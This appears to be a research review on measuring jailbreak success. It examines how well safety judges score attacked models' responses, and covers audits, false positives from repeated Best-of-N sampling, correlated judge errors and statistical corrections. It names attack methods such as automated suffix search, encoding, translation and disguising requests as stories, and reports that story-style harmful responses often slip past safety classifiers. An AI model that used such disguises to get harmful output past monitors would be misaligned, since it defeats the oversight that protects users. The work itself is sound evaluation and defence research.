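There is a good case for a strict standard that counts any attempt to comply as a failure. Safety training is supposed to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. If a model attempts to help but gets the facts wrong, only its lack of knowledge has prevented harm, and a later model may get them right. Yan and colleagues point out that a flawed answer can also be useful to an expert, who may be able to correct the errors or take an idea from it. A judge can also often recognise an attempt to comply without any knowledge of chemistry.

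Under this standard, a judge that sees only the text will count a deliberately fake answer as a successful attack, because the answer looks like an attempt to comply even though the model is refusing to help.

The case for counting only usable harm is that people mainly want to know whether a model makes harm easier. A judge that counts useless answers overstates the danger and can reward attacks that only produce threatening nonsense. Yan and colleagues expect attackers who rely on such a judge's feedback to improve the toxic language rather than the content. A usable-harm standard also catches responses that refuse but give away the information anyway, as the chatbot did when it mentioned the fountain.

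Whether a response could be used to cause harm is much harder to judge, because someone has to know whether the information is right. Criteria written for each request could help, as they did in law. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 37 jailbreak studies in *GuidedBench* and found that the studies' evaluation systems lacked such criteria. *JailMeter* (2026) partly addresses this by counting an attack as successful only if the response captures the malicious intent and gives a complete answer. It matched 97% of human labels on its own set of 330 responses, but a complete answer can still be wrong. Checking correctness would require expert reference answers, which would themselves be hazardous for the most dangerous requests.

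The two standards can also rank models differently. Suppose one model tries to comply with 30 of 100 attacks but gives usable information in only 2, while another tries to comply with 10 and gives usable information in 8. The second model looks three times safer if the judge counts attempts to comply, but four times more dangerous if it counts responses with usable information. A developer checking whether safety training worked should look mainly at attempts to comply, while one deciding whether a model is safe to release should give more weight to usable responses.

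## How accurate safety judges are on attacked models

A judge may misapply the definition of a successful attack even when testers agree on it. Developers usually check a safety judge against human labels on a fixed set of responses, and agreement is often high. But the responses it later judges can differ from that set in three ways.

Attacks can distort a model's responses, so it may reply in code, as part of a story or in half-broken text. When Bin Safi tested eight judges on Qwen2.5 7B's responses to 100 encoded requests, one judge counted 49 responses as non-refusals and another counted all 100. The rubric had no label for responses in which the model had decoded the request badly, so judges classified them differently.

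Judges can also disagree widely about attacks that use translation. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that puts requests into less widely used languages. A fine-tuned classifier scored the attack as successful in 62.7% of cases, while Qwen3-30B, using StrongREJECT's criteria, did so in 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

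Models also write differently, so a judge that works on one model's responses may fail on another's. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the judge GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with human labels (kappa) was 0.74 on one attacked model's responses and about 0 on those of two others.

Finally, some harms are harder to recognise than others. A threat of violence is usually obvious, but propaganda can consist of sentences that each look harmless, and a judge can't recognise misinformation without knowing the facts.

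### The "Coin Flip" audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined all three differences together. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench and put them to four open-weight models, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B. They used five methods of attack:

- sending the plain request repeatedly
- searching automatically for added text that makes the model comply
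- running a similar search guided by a judge's scores
- having a second model rewrite the request
- sending up to 10,000 slightly altered copies and keeping the response most likely to be harmful according to a judge, a method called Best-of-N

The researchers and hired labellers then scored 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A score of 3 or more counted as harmful even if the content was wrong, so the scores measure the models' willingness to comply rather than whether the responses could be used to cause harm. The researchers scored 2,370 of the responses themselves. They also reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

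The judges were four open safety classifiers: Aegis Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. For the main comparison, the researchers used 2,746 responses, split equally between harmful and harmless for every combination of model and attack. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time, and many of the judges' results were close to that. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 27B.

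A judge that scores harmful responses higher than harmless ones can still be inaccurate if its threshold for calling a response harmful is badly chosen. To check for this, the researchers plotted ROC curves, which show the share of harmful responses caught against the share of harmless ones flagged at every threshold. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's area under this curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no threshold would have made it reliable. Responses from the larger Qwen3 32B tended to be easier to judge.

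### What the near-chance result covers

The audit's finding that judges are near chance applies only to attacked models' responses that a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. The researchers ran this judge on all the responses before any human labelling and discarded those it did not flag, because labelling them would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. The remaining responses were therefore either really harmful or harmless ones that had misled this judge.

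People called 1,437 of these responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer responses at higher harm scores. StrongREJECT's precision on this sample was therefore only 22%.

The filter probably explains much of the low accuracy. Responses to plain requests were among the hardest to judge for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that distortion by attacks wasn't the main cause. Two of the same classifiers also did far better on an unfiltered set. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 100 responses, half of them harmful, from JailbreakBench, another jailbreak benchmark. The HarmBench classifier was right 83% of the time and Llama Guard 3 92%. Those scores may be too high, since the judges' training data could have included similar examples.

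A judge can be accurate overall and still give a badly wrong attack success rate. Suppose a test produces 900 clear refusals and 100 contested responses, of which 22 are harmful. A judge is right on 99% of the refusals and 55% of the contested responses, whether harmful or not. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, but it gives an attack success rate of about 5.6% when the true rate is 2.2%.

| | Responses | Really harmful | Judged harmful |
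|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusals | 900 | 0 | 9 |
| Contested | 100 | 22 | 47 |
| Total | 1,000 | 22 | 56 |

The judge agrees with people on 95% of the responses, so "a coin flip" is a poor description of its overall accuracy. But it reports two and a half times as many successful attacks as there are, so its accuracy on contested cases matters a great deal.

The audit is also limited because its four judges all date from 2024 and none was a frontier model. The researchers report that submitting harmful material for judgement often got their accounts suspended, which makes large tests of commercial judges difficult. The classifiers were built to apply their own definitions of harm, so some of their apparent errors may be disagreements with the audit's definition.

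### How repeated tries produce false successes

Testers usually count an attack as successful on a request if the judge flags any of the responses. The more responses an attack generates, the more chances the judge has to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − f)^K

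| Tries per request | False-positive rate of 0.1% | False-positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.996% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | almost 100% |

In the audit, Best-of-N could use 10,000 tries. With that many, a judge that mistakes one in a thousand harmless responses for harmful ones will almost certainly report a successful attack on a model that never complied.

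A judge can also have low precision despite a very low false-positive rate. If 3 of 10,000 responses are harmful, a judge that catches all 3 and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% will also flag about 10 harmless responses. Its precision is 3/13, or 23%, about the same as StrongREJECT's in the audit.

At 22% precision, a flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success. If five flagged responses are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 71%. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request. Someone still has to read the responses to find out whether any of them is a real success.

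Both calculations assume that the responses are independent, which is doubtful because responses to the same request tend to resemble each other. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless story may flag the next four for the same reason. In the extreme case, the flagged responses to any one request are either all real successes or all false positives. The chance that five flagged responses include a real success is then only 22%, the same as for one.

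False positives can also cluster on certain requests. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses to a tenth of the requests and none of the responses to the others. Its average false-positive rate is 0.1%. After 10,000 tries per request, it will report false successes on about 10% of requests, whereas a judge with a 0.1% rate on every request would do so on nearly all of them.

There is evidence that the odds vary between requests. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, fitted a statistical model to repeated attacks scored by an automated judge. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted values imply that a request one standard deviation harder than average is about a sixth as likely as an average one to produce a flagged response on each try. Attacks that use a judge's scores as feedback also break the assumption, because they can move towards responses that the judge wrongly flags.

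Repeated sampling can still reveal real weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. Qwen3-30B judged that the model had complied at least once with 50% of the requests. One of the researchers put the figure at about 42% after an informal reading, so most of the successes the judge counted were probably real.

### Corrected success rates and ReliableBench

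False positives can change which attack looks strongest. The audit corrects for them by multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision on that attack's responses. Suppose a judge reports a 90% success rate for one attack, with 20% precision, and a 50% success rate for another, with 60% precision. The corrected rates are 18% and 30%, which reverses the ranking. In one of the audit's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected one.

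This correction suits a test that stops at the first flagged response. It can underrate an attack that produces many flagged responses per request, since at least one of them may actually be harmful. It also leaves out harmful responses that the judge missed, which the audit could not count because of its filter. The new ranking is good evidence that the original one was unreliable, but the corrected rates are rough estimates.

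The audit also found that human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as the automated searches progressed, and that judges' accuracy did not consistently improve. One explanation is that these attacks mainly stop a model from refusing, without affecting how harmful its answer is. The filter may also contribute, because it removed most refusals from the early stages.

To make future tests more reliable, the researchers released *ReliableBench*, the 41 of their 100 requests on which judges were most accurate. Judges averaged 70% accuracy on these, compared with 57% on all 100 according to the paper's text, or 53% according to a figure caption. Some of the gain may be luck, because the researchers used the same labels to select the requests and to measure the improvement. The selection also favours harms that are easy to recognise, so a model could do well on *ReliableBench* and still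 be vulnerable to requests for subtler ones.

### Sensitivity to style

Eiras and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly by having a language model rewrite their 100 responses as bullet points, news reports and stories. A person labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels and matched at least 99% of them, so the rewriting had hardly changed which responses were harmful. The table gives the share of the 50 harmful responses that each judge missed.

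| Judge | Original | News style | Story style |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 2% |

The story style made the HarmBench classifier miss 12 more of the 50 harmful responses, raising its miss rate by 24 percentage points. WildGuard missed only five more, which could be partly chance. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer but wrongly flagged three more of the harmless responses. Bullet points made little difference to any judge. Bin Safi also found the weakness on stories in small general-purpose judges. It is likely to matter because attackers often disguise requests as fiction.

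In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether safety judges are swayed by apologetic wording, which models often use when they refuse. They asked 11 judges from 2023 and 2024 which of two responses was safer. The responses were identical except that one began with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time, with a net preference of 97 points on a scale where 0 means no preference. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, while Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points.

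This test magnifies small preferences because nothing else separates the two responses. The researchers therefore also compared responses from different models and added an apology to all of one model's responses. The apology changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points, and by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges. Swapping the order of the responses had a larger effect, of up to 29 points.

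A 15-point shift can still reverse many comparisons. If two models give the same harmful information but one apologises first, a judge may rate that one as safer. How well a judge agreed with people did not predict whether apologies would affect its ratings. The researchers point out that if most safe responses in a validation set contain apologies, a judge can score well by recognising apologies instead of safety.

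These changes in style were not designed to deceive, but people can also deliberately manipulate a judge's verdict by adding text to the response.

### Tests from 2026

Newer judges do better than chance, but few published tests combine a current frontier judge, responses from attacked models and human labels. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) includes several current models, but in its basic test they judged 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, none of them disguised, rather than responses. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a 2023 version of GPT-4 judged 100 responses that three experts had also labelled. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used a group of LLM judges on responses from attacked models.

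| Judge | Material | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Responses | 13% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | Plain requests | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Plain requests | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Plain requests | 21% | 15% |
| MLCommons group | Attacked responses | 16% | 38% |

The materials differ too much to rank the judges. GPT-4's good result shows that even an old general model can do well on a set that isn't limited to contested cases. That result comes from 38 harmful and 62 harmless responses, so the true error rates could be several percentage points higher or lower.

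The MLCommons result is the most relevant because it tests a judge built for responses to attacks on such responses. The judge detects refusals, decodes disguised text, and then scores separately whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it helps someone carry it out. The researchers chose the version with the best balance of errors, giving priority to catching harmful responses, but they still consider its error rates too high.

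Human disagreement is probably not the main reason for those errors. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses, and their reliability on the final verdict was 0.88. But most of the other 819 responses in the validation set had only one human label. The researchers also used this set to choose the judge, so its reported error rates may be too low.

The error rates also cannot describe the judge's performance in the benchmark itself. Nguyen and colleagues give the relationship between true and reported success:

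reported rate = (share of harmful responses caught × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

In validation, the MLCommons judge caught 83.6% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of responses, even if none were harmful. But the benchmark reported unsafe responses in only 18.65% of cases under attack. The false-positive rate must have been much lower than in validation, unless the judge missed nearly all the real harm. This may be because the validation set contained fewer easy refusals.

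This uncertainty makes some of the benchmark's results hard to interpret. Three of its eight models appeared safer under attack than with plain requests. These models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, but the judge may also have failed to decode harmful responses. Maple and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which explanation is right.

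Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that attack success rates are comparable only if each is a valid measure of the same thing. Using the same judge for two models does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge's error rates can differ between them.

The human ceiling, meaning how often people agree with each other, ranged from 76% to 85% in two studies. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with two human annotators on 82% and 81% of 288 responses, while the annotators agreed with each other on 76%. Half of the responses were labeled harmful, so the model's agreement was well above chance, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that judges perform like coin flips. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of people agreed on 85% of a sample of Qwen's responses and 79% of a sample of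 Gemma's. But people agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash less than half the time when it had called a response evasive, so contested responses were difficult for a newer general model too.

Current judges can also change their verdicts when they see the same item again. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, the LLM judges did so in 4.0 to 8.6% of cases. If an attempt to mislead a judge changes 5% of its verdicts, that may just be ordinary variation. A judge's written reasoning can also conflict with its score. While preparing *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), researchers found that this often happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AgentHarm, a safety benchmark. They replaced it with Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have the problem.

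Judges do better when a successful attack is defined by an event that anyone can check. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested attacks on AI agents, which can act as well as write text. An attack counted as successful only if it had a specified effect, such as making the agent take a forbidden action. Merely reading or containing malicious text did not count. Two judges agreed with manual checks of the agents' records in 94% and 98% of sampled cases. In every disagreement, the judge had reported a successful attack when the required effect was missing.

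## Errors that generator and judge share

Developers often respond to an unreliable judge by adding more judges, or by choosing one from a different company than the generator's. Both help only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Two models have correlated errors if they make the same mistakes more often than their accuracies alone would predict. If each is wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4%. If both are wrong on 12%, their errors are correlated.

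Correlated errors differ from low accuracy because a judge can make many mistakes unrelated to the generator's, or only a few that nearly all coincide with them. Correlated errors also differ from self-preference, because a judge may prefer its own style when two answers are equally correct, and it may share a false belief with a model that writes very differently.

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The table compares two judges that each accept 90% of the right answers. One misses 20% of the errors, while the other shares the generator's blind spots and misses 60%.

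| | Separate blind spots | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 720 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 5% | 14% |

Both columns could describe the same judge with two different generators. A developer who validated the judge only on the first generator's answers would measure a 20% miss rate and would not know that the rate was three times higher for the second.

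### Measuring how alike two models are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity called CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement between two models on multiple-choice questions. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add the products, then average over all questions. C is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. If every question has m options, and the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, then:

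C = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

The last term assumes that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, C = 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If they choose the same option on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Unlike CAPA, an older measure called error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

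The researchers then had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without reference answers. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure accuracy and similarity. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

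Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. The control is imperfect, since a model's multiple-choice accuracy may differ from the accuracy of its written answers. Goel and colleagues call the effect "affinity bias", but a judge that merely shared the generator's factual errors would give the same scores.

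They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

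### Shared thinking or hard questions?

Picking the same wrong option more often than random choice would predict is a low bar, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Unrelated models can also fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models are each wrong on 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Each is wrong on 20% overall, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. If their errors are independent only within each half, both will be wrong on (0.05² + 0.35²) / 2, or 6.25%.

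In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-examined the data from both leaderboards using a baseline that also accounted for difficulty. The excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This does not show that models answer independently, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. A misconception that all the models share therefore looks like a hard question. When the researchers included only OpenAI models, the correlation between those models seemed to disappear, and it returned as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, and they conclude that they cannot tell from their results which explanation is right.

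The cause of shared errors affects the remedy, but not how many errors the judge misses. If the generator and judge both fail because the questions are hard, replacing the judge with an equally capable one from another company will not help much.

The amount of overlap also varies with the task and the models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. On everyday calculation problems, *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between models' successes and failures. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, but it used 62 questions, so the true value could plausibly be from about −0.1 to 0.4.

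### Why juries help less than expected

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The jury's accuracy is therefore 89.6%, almost ten points higher than any member's. Now suppose all three judges get certain items wrong, while their errors on the other items remain independent. In the table, each judge's overall accuracy stays at 80%.

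| Items that fool all three judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89.6% |
| 10% | 86.9% |
| 15% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 80.0% |

In the last row, the judges make no other mistakes, so voting doesn't improve accuracy. A jury can also do worse than its members. With three judges, if each pair is wrong together on a different 10% of items, every judge is right 80% of the time but the majority is right only 70% of the time.

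Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the loss with nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey sampling:

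effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With r at 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding judges cannot raise that total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, unless their errors are less correlated with those of the other judges.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. When all nine judges gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation, and weighting their votes by accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points.

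Many of these items are ambiguous, so the judges may sometimes have shared a defensible reading that most people rejected. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. In a test of preferences between pairs of chatbot responses, the figure was 2.0.

Kohli emphasises that the best single judge matched or beat the panel in every test. On the main set, Qwen3-32B alone scored 71.8%. But finding the best judge requires human labels, and the nine judges averaged about 67.5%. The panel was therefore a reasonable choice for anyone who did not know which judge to trust.

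Polling models that answer questions has the same limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Voting does remove errors that vary at random. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave a small model 300 claims with relevant evidence. It judged 186 correctly in a single reading and 196 by majority vote over five readings with the evidence in different orders. Pooling also improved the grading of German law scripts, but the jury in the Rwandan medical study did little better than its best member.

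Judges with different designs can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested specialised grading models that return probabilities without writing out any reasoning. General LLM judges repeated most of these models' confident errors. When one of the models, Jev, was confidently wrong, the general judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. More expensive judges from the same companies also repeated most of the errors.

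However, some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed.

### Safety judges that agree and are wrong

The audit *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested whether agreement among its four safety classifiers was a sign that they were right. Its Judge Concordance score measures agreement on a single response. If p is the share of judges that call the response harmful, the score is:

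concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The agreement score is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for an even split. The researchers averaged this score over the responses to each harmful request and compared it with the judges' accuracy. Agreement did not reliably predict accuracy, and on several requests the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently wrong.

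The researchers also released *JudgeStressTest*, a set of 971 responses on which at most one of the judges matched the human label. To check whether such responses would also be difficult for a new judge, they set aside each judge in turn and selected the responses that all the others got wrong. Three of the judges were right on 51 to 59% of responses overall, but on only 17 to 30% of the selected ones.

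Selecting hard items contributes to this drop. Responses that three judges get wrong are likely to be difficult for a fourth, even if the judges share no particular flaw. Responses with wrong human labels would also be overrepresented in such a set, because judges that rated them correctly would be marked wrong.

Difficulty alone would not normally push a judge's accuracy far below 50% on a balanced set, because a judge that cannot tell whether a response is harmful should still be right about half the time. An accuracy of 17% means something in the responses or the labels leads the judges to the same wrong verdict. The cause could be a shared sensitivity to alarming language, or a definition of harm that differs from the audit's. Adding another judge of the same kind would not fix either problem.

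### Does the generator's mistake also mislead the judge?

These studies show that models often make the same mistakes when they answer or judge the same items separately. But whatever misled a generator will not necessarily mislead its judge, because the judge has a finished answer to examine and may have documents that the generator lacked. Goel and colleagues leave the relationship between similarity and checking for future work.

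Some indirect evidence makes it likely that judges often miss a generator's errors. GPT-4o agreed much less with finance experts on questions it could not answer itself, and models tend to fail on the same questions. Kim and colleagues also show that judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company. But they used each judge's own answers as the answer key, so by definition a judge in their test accepts any mistake it shares with the model it is judging.

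The largest direct test is *When Does Verification Pay Off?* by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025). They had 37 models answer questions from nine sets covering maths, logic and factual knowledge, and had models check their own and each other's answers. They measured success by verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example at the start of this section, the gain is 15 points when the generator and judge have separate blind spots and 6 points when they share them.

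The more a judge's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Models that solved problems better also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Low ability does not easily explain this, since the same judges did better on other models' work.

This is good evidence for the inference, but it is correlational. Lu and colleagues measured similarity from the text of whole solutions, including correct ones, so a judge might have responded to familiar reasoning or style instead of a shared false belief. A stronger test would give the same wrong answers to equally accurate judges, only some of which had made the same mistakes when answering the questions themselves.

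*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found that judges with source texts caught errors in their own answers almost as often as in other models' answers. GPT, Grok and Gemini models each judged their own answers and those of the other two. When a model had adopted a planted error in its answer, the judges flagged it 82.8% of the time on average in their own work and 83.3% in another model's. Because the researchers planted the errors, the results provide little evidence about false beliefs that a generator and judge both learned in training.

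In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models applied concepts consistently. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answer its own question. The more consistent models were also more likely to repeat medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers accounted for benchmark performance.

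The study covered only ten models and did not test whether they would approve those mistakes in someone else's answer. It does show why a model's approval of its own work is weak evidence. If a model applies the same wrong idea when it writes and when it reviews, its review will be perfectly consistent with its answer.

### Judges from another model family

It is sensible to have a model from a different family check an answer, rather than the model that wrote it. Lu and colleagues found that checking across families brought the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. The newest reasoning models in their study gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they had already done so while answering. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions.

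Checking helped more in maths and logic than in factual recall, where a judge needs much the same knowledge as the generator. Medical, legal and financial questions, where developers most need help, often depend on such knowledge, so a judge from a different model family may help least with them.

Choosing judges from different companies also does little to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.9 independent votes, less than the full panel was worth.

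Pavlíček and colleagues tested the idea in a fact-checking system with separate roles. Two models quoted evidence for or against a claim, and an auditor decided what each quotation established without seeing which side had proposed it. A program then derived the verdict from the remaining findings. When the system reached a verdict, it was correct 77 to 81% of the time, depending on the auditor. Using a larger auditor, or one from another model family, did not make the verdicts more accurate. It also did not make the system's errors more independent of the errors made by a single judge reading the same evidence.

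Judges can also disagree because they differ over policy, as they probably did when Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested judges on financial advice, so disagreement does not prove useful diversity. A developer needs a judge that is right where the generator is wrong, and checking for that requires examples of the generator's own errors.

When the generator and judge lack the same fact, supplying it can help more than changing the judge. In the finance study, human-written reference answers greatly improved GPT-4o's grading on questions it could not answer itself.

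## Correcting judge scores with a small set of human labels

An average score from an unreliable judge can still be useful if a developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Measuring these error rates requires human labels for only a sample of the responses.

### Removing a known error rate

Two numbers describe the mistakes of a judge that passes or fails responses. Sensitivity is the share of good responses that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad responses that it fails. The observed pass rate mixes good responses with bad ones that the judge passed by mistake. Knowing both numbers makes it possible to work backwards to the true rate:

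true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. Suppose a judge passes 60% of responses, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%.

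The same judge overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it, so models look more alike than they are. A real gap of 10 points between two models shows up as 6.

In a safety test, sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it does not flag. The formula also accounts for harmful responses that the judge missed, which multiplying by precision, as the *Coin Flip* audit did, does not.

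The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. Having too few human labels also makes the correction unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

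### Error rates measured on other material

The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on new responses as on the labelled ones. Suppose the judge in the first example has a specificity of only 0.55 in a new domain, because the wrong answers there are harder to spot. If it again passes 60% of responses, the true rate is 0.15 / 0.45, or 33%. A developer who reused the old specificity would report 50%.

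Sometimes a judge's error rates from validation clearly don't fit the benchmark responses. Using the MLCommons safety judge's validation error rates to correct the share of responses that its benchmark reported as unsafe under attack gives an impossible true rate of −42%.

Correction can produce a plausible but wrong result when a judge's error rates differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge was much worse at spotting Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's, so no single set of error rates suited both models.

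Lee and colleagues point out that the formula still works when new material contains more wrong answers of the same kinds, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The formula fails when the answers are wrong in different ways, which is likely when a developer moves from general chat to medicine, or from plain requests to disguised ones. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, and making weaker claims when the rates differ or the judge's accuracy is close to chance.

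### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the judge's bias directly, without using sensitivity or specificity:

1. The judge grades every response.
2. People label a random sample of the same responses.
3. The developer compares the two pass rates on the sample. The difference is an estimate of the judge's bias.
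4. The developer subtracts that bias from the judge's pass rate on the remaining responses.

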